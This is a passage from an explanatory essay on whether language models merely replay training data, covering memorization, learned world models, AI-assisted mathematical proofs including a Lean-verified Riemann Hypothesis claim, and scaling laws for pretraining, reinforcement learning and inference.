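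The figure of 3.6 bits is also far from settled. A trillion-parameter model is 50,000 times the size of the largest model used to estimate it. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits in an experiment with random labels. At either rate, a model could store even less of its training data.

So a large model almost certainly isn't a recording of everything it has read. But 8% of 15 trillion tokens is 1.2 trillion tokens, or about ten million books. A model could memorize every passage that people are at all likely to ask for without memorizing most of its training data. It could therefore still be Block's hybrid of partial memory and clever tricks.

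In the second half of the experiment, Morris and colleagues trained models on web text after carefully removing duplicates. With small training sets, the models memorized individual passages. Once the data exceeded their capacity, they memorized less of each passage and became better at predicting text they had not seen. One explanation is that a model without room to store each example separately has to store what the examples have in common. With enough data, the models completed training passages correctly no more often than new ones, so even their exact matches were the result of prediction. Commercial training data is less thoroughly cleaned, which is presumably why commercial models still memorize *Alice*.

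### Maps inside models

A model that does more than store passages may have learned something about the world the text describes. In 2022, researchers trained an early GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. According to Transformer, the model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play.

The researchers established this by first training a simpler network to work out what was on each square from the model's internal activity. They then altered that activity to match a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. This worked even for some positions that could never occur in a real game, so a stored list of games could not have supplied the right moves for them.

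In a later and much less encouraging experiment, researchers trained models to give turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City. The directions were nearly flawless, but the map of the city that the models had implicitly learned contained nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets. The directions also became much worse when the researchers added detours.

The two results are compatible. Othello has 64 squares and a few exact rules, so a correct model of the board is a fairly compact way to predict legal moves. Manhattan and its surroundings have far more detail, and many separate local patterns may be enough for almost every trip. Both experiments used small models trained for a single task, so neither shows how much of a frontier model's knowledge is coherent. They do show that nearly perfect performance on familiar cases is poor evidence of a coherent map, so changing the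 problem is a better way to test what a model has learned.

### Changing a familiar problem

A simple way to test whether a model is repeating its training data is to take a well-known test question and change a detail that should not affect the method. In 2024, a team at Apple did this with grade-school arithmetic. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five. Adding irrelevant details like this one lowered the scores of every model the team tested, in some cases drastically.

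The kiwi mistake is not verbatim recall, since a model reciting a stored answer would not have subtracted anything. It looks more like a bad generalization from textbook problems, in which nearly every number matters. Children make the same sort of mistake, though people often cite results of this kind as proof that models only match patterns. The models tested are now several generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what current models can do.

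Altered problems have another weakness as evidence, because a skeptic can say that any problem the model solves was still close to something in its training data. The most demanding version of the test uses a problem that nobody has solved. The model can't have memorized a solution, although pieces of one may be scattered through the literature.

### Mathematics that nobody had published

Mathematics is a good place to look for such results because open problems are public and proofs can be checked. For more than a year, OpenAI has evaluated its models partly by giving them open problems. It reports that a recent model, which was better at predicting text than its predecessors, started producing important results one after another. This is the company's account of its own product, so cases where outsiders can inspect the proof are more useful.

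In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model, attempted the Riemann Hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. It failed, but it raised the known lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians examined the work, and that an employee worked with Claude to write a version that a computer could check. The company also sent the paper to two outside experts. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers, but noted that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to one.

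Credit for AI mathematics can be hard to assign, as a quarrel the following month showed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, one of the Anthropic mathematicians who had examined the August result, posted papers showing that solutions to certain equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, even if the outside force on the fluid is smooth. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version with an outside force of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about such equations.

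Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, notes that both projects relied on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean. Buckmaster had checked proofs of the three results he and Alpöge made public, and held back a fourth because its check was unfinished. Their work built on a research program that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had started.

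Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Lean cannot settle this kind of dispute, because it can establish that a theorem is true but not who had which idea or how much the AI agents relied on earlier work.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … extended to complex values of s. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of 1/2. This would mean the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

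Alpöge published a four-page note and roughly 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he had a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable.

Lean checked the proof independently of Claude, and nobody had to read it. Lean's kernel, a small piece of code, goes through a proof step by step and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this literal procedure with the statistical workings of an AI model.

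A checker can still be given the wrong theorem, and software has bugs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, describes how volunteers checked for both problems. They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, a large library of theorems proved in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The communities declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

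Alpöge also claimed a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the conjecture to a wider family of functions. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the verified files cover the Dirichlet L-functions in that family, but not the broadest form of the conjecture. On November 22, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the original problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

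The communities' statement doesn't mention Claude. The available information about its contribution comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes it. He says he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the suggested length as the square root of X, a quantity in the argument.

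Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, may make no sense. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". It would be odd to say that he supplied the reasoning in those parts and Claude repeated it.

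Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof is very likely correct but that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. That may change fairly soon. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has posted a draft explanation of the methods. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If so, most of the original length was unnecessary, and the underlying argument may be short enough for people to study.

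### Whether proof search is still recombination

The proof is very hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only return stored answers, because no earlier proof was known. It is unlikely that the training data contained an unpublished one, since mathematicians had been looking for a proof for 167 years.

Defenders of the playback argument reply that searching for a proof is itself a kind of recombination. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who founded the company behind the butterfly-wing design, holds a version of this view. He compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has small holes. He argues that because the model's parameters are fixed after training, it can recombine what it has stored but cannot produce truly new ideas by itself. Cao has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because his company combines language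 models with a different kind of reasoning software.

Cao's view has a fair amount of merit in this case. Stepanov's proof and theta lifts were both in the literature, and by his own account it was Alpöge who saw how to put one in place of part of the other. Claude's contribution may have been an enormous amount of skilled assembly. The communities' statement refers to the proof's "new ideas", but it is hard to say how new they are until people have understood the argument. If mathematicians extract a concept from the proof and use it elsewhere, Cao's claim will be much harder to defend.

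The reply has the same problem as calling AlphaZero's moves playback, because it applies equally well to the proofs that people write. The hard part, for both people and machines, is choosing which pieces to combine. If a proof requires 20 decisions with 1,000 reasonable options each, there are 10^60 possible combinations, too many for any amount of hardware to try. Other mathematicians had the same published pieces and did not find the combination that works.

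Cao's point about fixed parameters is also weaker than it sounds. A model working on a long problem can write down intermediate results and use them later, even though they were not in its parameters when it started. A separate limitation is that the model loses these results when the session ends unless something saves them.

"Playback" can mean following fixed rules, which every computer does, and in that sense the word rules out very little. It can mean returning stored output, which language models do for some passages of some books. It can also mean recombining pieces of the training data, which describes what language models do if a piece can be as small as a single step in a proof. But that is no reason to expect that they will produce nothing important.

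Defenders of the argument make a stronger point when they point out that mathematics, like chess, suits machines unusually well because a program can reliably reject bad attempts. OpenAI reportedly spent $15 million and ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel to get its Navier–Stokes result. That approach is much less useful for managing a hospital or deciding whether to enter a new market, because nobody can check so many attempts automatically, and it may take years to find out whether even one of them was any good.

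## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

A company has to pay for a large training run before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. To plan the run, its researchers train many smaller models and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that relates performance to the resources used. Scaling laws are the best quantitative reason to expect more computing power to produce better models, but they predict a model's prediction error more reliably than its abilities.

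### The pretraining law

Pretraining laws predict an error called the loss. To calculate it, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each correct token in a test text, and average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it 1/7 would have a loss of about 1.95.

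The standard formula for the loss at the end of pretraining is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five symbols from experiments:

- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, write that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", meaning the unpredictability of the text itself. Even an ideal predictor could not be sure how a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" will go on.
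- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. The exponent a determines how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, and b determines how fast that shrinks.

The last two terms together make up the reducible loss.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported earlier versions of this formula, based on training models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, meaning each doubling of a resource cut the loss by the same percentage, provided the other resources weren't limiting performance. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network had little effect. These early formulas had no E, although Kaplan and colleagues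 noted that the curve would have to flatten before the loss reached zero. They recommended using most additional compute to train bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier advice partly to the use of one training schedule for every run, which understated how well shorter runs could do.

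The constants in Chinchilla's published scaling formula were wrong, though its practical advice was sound. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart by reading each model's loss from the color of its dot. They found that the formula fitted these points badly. Rounding explained part of the error. The rest came from a fitting program that had stopped too early, as one of Chinchilla's developers confirmed. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla was trained with. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) has since confirmed the practical advice. However, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices about training and curve fitting may lead to significantly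 different conclusions.

### The cost of halving the reducible loss

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute, C, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is about 6ND. With a fixed budget, a developer can enlarge the model only by training it on less text. The split is best when shifting a little compute between model size and text no longer lowers the loss, which happens when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. If a developer keeps to the best split as the budget grows, the two reducible terms stay in proportion, so halving the reducible loss means halving both.

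Halving the first term takes 2^(1/a) times the parameters, and halving the second takes 2^(1/b) times the data. Compute grows by the product, 2^(1/a + 1/b). Because 1/a + 1/b equals (a + b)/ab, the loss with the best split is

L = E + constant × C^(−ab/(a + b))

The fraction ab/(a + b) is the compute-optimal exponent. The two sets of constants give different costs:

| Fit | E | a | b | ab/(a + b) | Parameters | Data | Compute |
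|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | × 7.7 | × 11.4 | × 88 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | × 7.3 | × 6.7 | × 49 |

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss comes to 1.974, of which 1.817 is irreducible and 0.157 is reducible. A model trained with 49 times the compute would have about 510 billion parameters, 9.3 trillion tokens of training data and a loss of about 1.896. The geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens would rise from 13.9% to 15.0%, while an infinitely large model trained on infinite data would reach 16.2%.

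The floor, E, is much less certain than these decimals suggest. The two estimates of it differ by 0.12, which is most of the reducible loss that the corrected formula predicts for Chinchilla. Both formulas fit the models they were based on fairly well, so they can give similar predictions for the next few increases in scale but different predictions for how much further loss can eventually fall.

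### Two readings of one curve

The law lets someone planning a training run predict how much a given increase in compute will reduce the loss. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the laws as being, at their core, about how to divide compute between model size and data, and they work well for that purpose. A skeptic would point out that, under the same law, reducing the loss by 4% takes 49 times the compute.

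Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues for the second reading in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times as much compute as the model before. Ord observes that in most areas of life, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring an improvement, and would take a constant need for such increases as a sign that the approach was failing. Researchers usually plot the curves on logarithmic axes, which make a power law look like a straight line and hide how much it flattens.

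Ord uses the 2020 law, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. Halving the loss then takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. This factor is much larger than 49 because it applies to the whole loss, and the 2020 formula has no floor. If the later formula is right, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss, because 92% of it is irreducible.

In Ord's view, better algorithms ease the problem but do not remove it, because they reduce the compute needed for a given result without changing the exponent. The next improvement still takes many times more compute than the last. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, treats the compute in the law as an abstract amount of work, separate from the practical burden of doing it. Progress can then continue despite diminishing returns if engineers keep finding more efficient ways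 to do the work.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ord's complaint is about progress per unit of resources, and he agrees that progress over time has been impressive. By the estimates he uses, bigger training runs and better algorithms together are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute each year. At that rate, a 49-fold increase takes about 19 months. Ord also accepts that the economic value of AI may rise much faster than its technical quality, in which case the spending could make sense even if each increase in compute improves quality only slightly. But neither the growth in spending nor the supply of new text can continue indefinitely.

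### How small gains can matter

A more direct reply to Ord is that a small drop in loss can bring a large gain in ability. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy or unimportant. Suppose that one token in a thousand is decisive, such as a step that a proof depends on, and that a larger model raises the probability of getting it right from 1% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the loss falls by only ln(90)/1,000, or about 0.0045.

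Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make a related argument about long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. The length of task, H, that it completes with probability s is therefore

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate at each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance with about 693 steps. On a test of single steps, the improvement would be only 0.9 percentage points.

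The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested what happens in practice with a simple, repetitive task. They gave models a dictionary that matched common words with numbers, and at each turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but without written reasoning, even the accuracy of the best model tested this way, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size, although the study tested at most four sizes in each model family.

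Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Increasing model size did not fix this, but letting models reason before answering did. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn. So the argument from compounding is correct, but part of the improvement came from reasoning rather than from a bigger network. The formula also requires accuracy per step, which no scaling law predicts for a task such as running a laboratory.

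### From loss to ability

No law predicts which skill appears at which loss. The pretraining formula might forecast a loss of 1.90 for the next model, but it can't be used to tell whether that model will find a subtle bug or plan an experiment. Developers learn this by testing models or by fitting separate curves to test scores, though these curves are usually less regular than those for loss. Reports that scaling has "stopped working" can therefore be hard to interpret. The loss may be higher than predicted, or it may have fallen as predicted without making the model any more useful.

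AI abilities may change abruptly even when the loss falls smoothly, which would complicate the link between the two. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called such abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. A sum with a five-digit answer, for example, counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, its score on whole answers rises from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. The score seems to leap even though the underlying skill improves steadily. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the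 improvement in arithmetic looked much smoother.

Their explanation probably accounts for many of the jumps, but not all of them. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tests, models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. They identified these levels after training the models, so their work doesn't show how to predict the next one. Even when a partial-credit score improves smoothly, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, because a single serious error can make a whole bridge design unusable.

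### Scaling reinforcement learning

For the RL stage, researchers usually predict a test score instead of the loss. A score can't go above 100%, so an ordinary power law is a poor fit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve, which in slightly altered notation is

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

R(C) is the share of attempts at unfamiliar problems that succeed after training with RL compute C. R₀ is the share at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and k determines how steep the curve is. A model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and k = 1, succeeds on 40% of attempts at C_mid. Ten times that compute raises its success rate to about 56%, and a hundred times raises it to just under 60%.

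Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time for their experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. In their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and used it to predict scores over the next 50,000. The actual scores followed the prediction closely.

The ceiling was higher for a bigger model, and it also depended on the training recipe. Computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Other choices that many researchers had expected to raise the ceiling mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. Some methods that looked better in small runs had lower ceilings in large ones. The curve's ceiling therefore applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, and is not a general limit on reinforcement learning.

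*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most training runs stop long before the plateau. In that range, a simpler formula in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points also fits well. The study found that extrapolating to up to twice the compute was highly reliable in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Pretraining trends span more than seven orders of magnitude, so RL laws give much weaker support than pretraining laws to forecasts about models a thousand times larger.

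In October 2025, Ord compared the returns to RL with the returns to inference, using charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, o1. Both charts showed scores on the same mathematics competition over a roughly hundredfold increase in compute. More inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope was about half as steep, so getting from 20% to 80%, which took 100 times more inference, would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more RL. In a later chart that included o1's successor, o3, scores rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, which seemed to confirm this.

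At first, companies could nevertheless get gains from RL with little added compute, because they had been using so little for it. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, RL used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two use the same amount, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that the period of gains from RL for little added compute was nearly over. He made an educated guess that an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

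The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence for the slope is limited. It comes mainly from OpenAI's charts for one kind of problem, and the company removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. Experiments by Khatri and colleagues also show that a better recipe can change both the steepness of the curve and its ceiling. Companies can also use inference to improve training by letting a model reason at great length, keeping the answers that pass a check, and training its successor to reach them more directly. So Ord's 10,000-to-100 ratio is best treated as a description of early reasoning models rather than a law of reinforcement learning.

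### Scaling inference

More inference compute often improves results in a similar way. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI abilities, describes two common cases, in which each tenfold increase in spending either adds about the same number of points to the score or multiplies it by about the same factor.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested frontier models with different token budgets on seven benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased success on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the cybersecurity tasks needed more than ten million tokens. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the normal budget. Extra compute helped most when a model could check its own work, for example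 by running code, and newer models gained more from it than older ones.

The institute also found that tasks that take people longer need disproportionately more tokens. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against treating every rise in inference costs as a sign of diminishing returns. A company may be spending more because its model now does a week's work instead of an hour's. Higher spending makes AI less competitive with people only when the compute for a job costs more relative to what a person would charge for the same job.

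James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (November 9, 2026) draws a further distinction between gains up to the amount of compute per task that a model used in training and gains beyond it. For example, suppose a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. With the older kind of scaling, it improves as its budget approaches 100,000 tokens and then stops, so a million tokens would be no better. With the newer kind, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation", it keeps improving at a million tokens or more.

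A few unusually long problems in training could blur the line, so Tillman places it at the task size below which 99% of the training compute was spent. He then describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of that size at which performance stops rising, so a model that improves up to 20 times that size has a ceiling of 20. The slope is the gain beyond the line divided by the gain that the earlier curve predicted. If a model scores 50% at the line and the curve predicts 70% at ten times the compute, an actual score of 60% gives a slope of 0.5.

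Tillman thinks that the first reasoning models, such as o1, extrapolated little or not at all, and that companies began to master extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to be easiest in fields like mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognize partial progress. Outsiders rarely know how much compute a model used per task in training, so they can't easily check this.

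If he is right, a developer can reach high performance on very long problems without paying to train on problems of that length, so the poor returns to RL are less of an obstacle. It also means a test with a modest budget may underestimate what a model can do with a large one. But the user pays for extrapolation on every task, whereas the cost of training is spread over everyone who uses the model.

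### What lies at the bottom of the curve

The scaling hypothesis also assumes that a model far enough down the curve would be generally intelligent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this assumption explicit in his essay *Will scaling work?* (2023), claiming that an AI that reached the irreducible loss would be "smart enough to automate most cognitive labor". A reasonable argument for this is that predicting the next paragraph of a physics textbook is much easier for someone who understands the physics, and a perfect predictor would have to exploit every such regularity in everything people have written.

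The imaginary skeptic in Patel's essay, which is written as a debate, replies that models already predict the next token better than people do. People are generally intelligent even though they are bad at this task, so general intelligence doesn't require skill at it. A model whose loss fell to E might still be generally intelligent, but the scaling law can't show that it would be. E is a property of the text the model predicts. A model that reached E on a million weather reports would predict weather reports as well as any model could, but it wouldn't need general intelligence to do so.

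Real training data is far richer than that, which is why Patel's claim is plausible at all. But even a perfect predictor of human text predicts what people would write, including their mistakes, and people leave much of what they know unwritten. It would also remain a fixed set of parameters. If AGI means a system that can learn a new job over several months, low loss on old text is at best indirect evidence of it. No model will reach E, because each halving of the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute. The formula also does not show whether a loss well above E would be good enough.

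Critics of scaling can also read too much into a curve. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and used a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. He found that the curve flattened near 95% and concluded that scale alone was no longer the path to AGI. But he used the exponent for parameters, 0.34, as the exponent for compute, which is only about half as large. More importantly, scores on any test must flatten as they approach 100%, whether or not the models are still improving at other things. By Shukla's own figures, one of the two models he used to anchor the curve had already received enough compute to reach his threshold for AGI.

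## How much of the recent progress came from more computing power

AI systems can do far more than they could in 2023. Companies now use far more computation to train and run them, but they have also changed their training methods, their data and the way models work on a problem, so the increase in computation isn't enough to show that the extra hardware caused the improvement.

### The gains to be explained

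Scores on any one test stop rising as they approach 100%, so tracking several years of progress requires a broader measure. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release in March 2023. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. As with an IQ test, a rise from 120 to 130 is not necessarily the same amount of progress as a rise from 150 to 160.

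METR's time horizon measures models in a more natural unit, human working time. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, and a model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The horizon grew 180-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, in about three years. METR has since estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest that METR's current tasks can measure.

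The newest horizons are also the least reliable. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of the model's limits, and the estimated horizon ranges from 5 to 66 hours. Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research tasks inside OpenAI are much shorter.

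Some researchers doubt that the growth is exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that its steepest point had already passed. The Mythos result came later and doesn't look much like a slowdown, though it is only one uncertain measurement. They also propose a model that is more useful here, in which a system's base ability and reasoning ability improve at separate rates, so one can improve while the other stands still.

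### OpenAI's loss series

The best public evidence on base ability comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which the company published in November 2026. It gives the log-perplexity, also called the loss, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each base model on the same code from its own codebase, which it held out of training so that the models would have to predict the code rather than remember it. The loss leaves out whatever RL and long reasoning add later, because it is measured on the base model.

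GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began resolving open mathematics problems about 0.76. The geometric mean of the probabilities they gave to the correct tokens therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Most of that fall is very recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate and takes slightly less than one at the later rate. The steeper line rests on only a few models from a single year, though these do not include an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss.

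The gentler line also averages over an uneven period. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that it then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to AI systems automating some of the work. It says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI groups research and compute together, so its explanation doesn't show how much a bigger training run contributed by itself. The chart doesn't show this either, because its horizontal axis is dates. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted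 against training FLOP. That plot would show whether the 2026 models lie further along the old curve, which would point to more compute, or below it, which would point to better methods or data.

Even with the FLOP figures, converting the fall in loss into an amount of compute would require knowing the irreducible loss. Suppose that loss on OpenAI's code falls with compute as in the corrected Chinchilla formula, where the compute-optimal exponent is 0.178. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 then corresponds to about 7 times as much compute if the irreducible loss is 0.4, and about 40 times as much if it is 0.6. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI doesn't know the irreducible loss.

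### Doubts about the measurement

A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can change the loss even if the model is no better or worse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and GPT-4o used a newer one, o200k. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. If a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one, each new token covers slightly more text and is harder to predict, so an equally good model has a higher loss per token. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.859 per old token. Correcting for this would show some progress during the flat stretch around 2024, but it wouldn't remove the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

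Toby Ord, the philosopher who questioned the returns to scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of held-out code is small. Small samples give noisy results, although comparisons between models are less noisy than single scores because every model predicts the same code.

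The choice of code as the test material may matter more. If OpenAI put more code into the training data for its 2026 models, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on history or medicine. Pachocki accepts that performance on code is a poor guide to the general ability of the older GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. A fall of 0.15 on one company's code therefore can't establish that the models improved equally on everything else, though the mathematical results suggest that they improved on more than code.

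In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) responded in December with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also declines over time. Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The two curves can't show whose models predict better, because the companies train on different data and measure loss on different text, but they make it somewhat less likely that pretraining progress is limited to OpenAI's test set.

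### Progress without a lower loss

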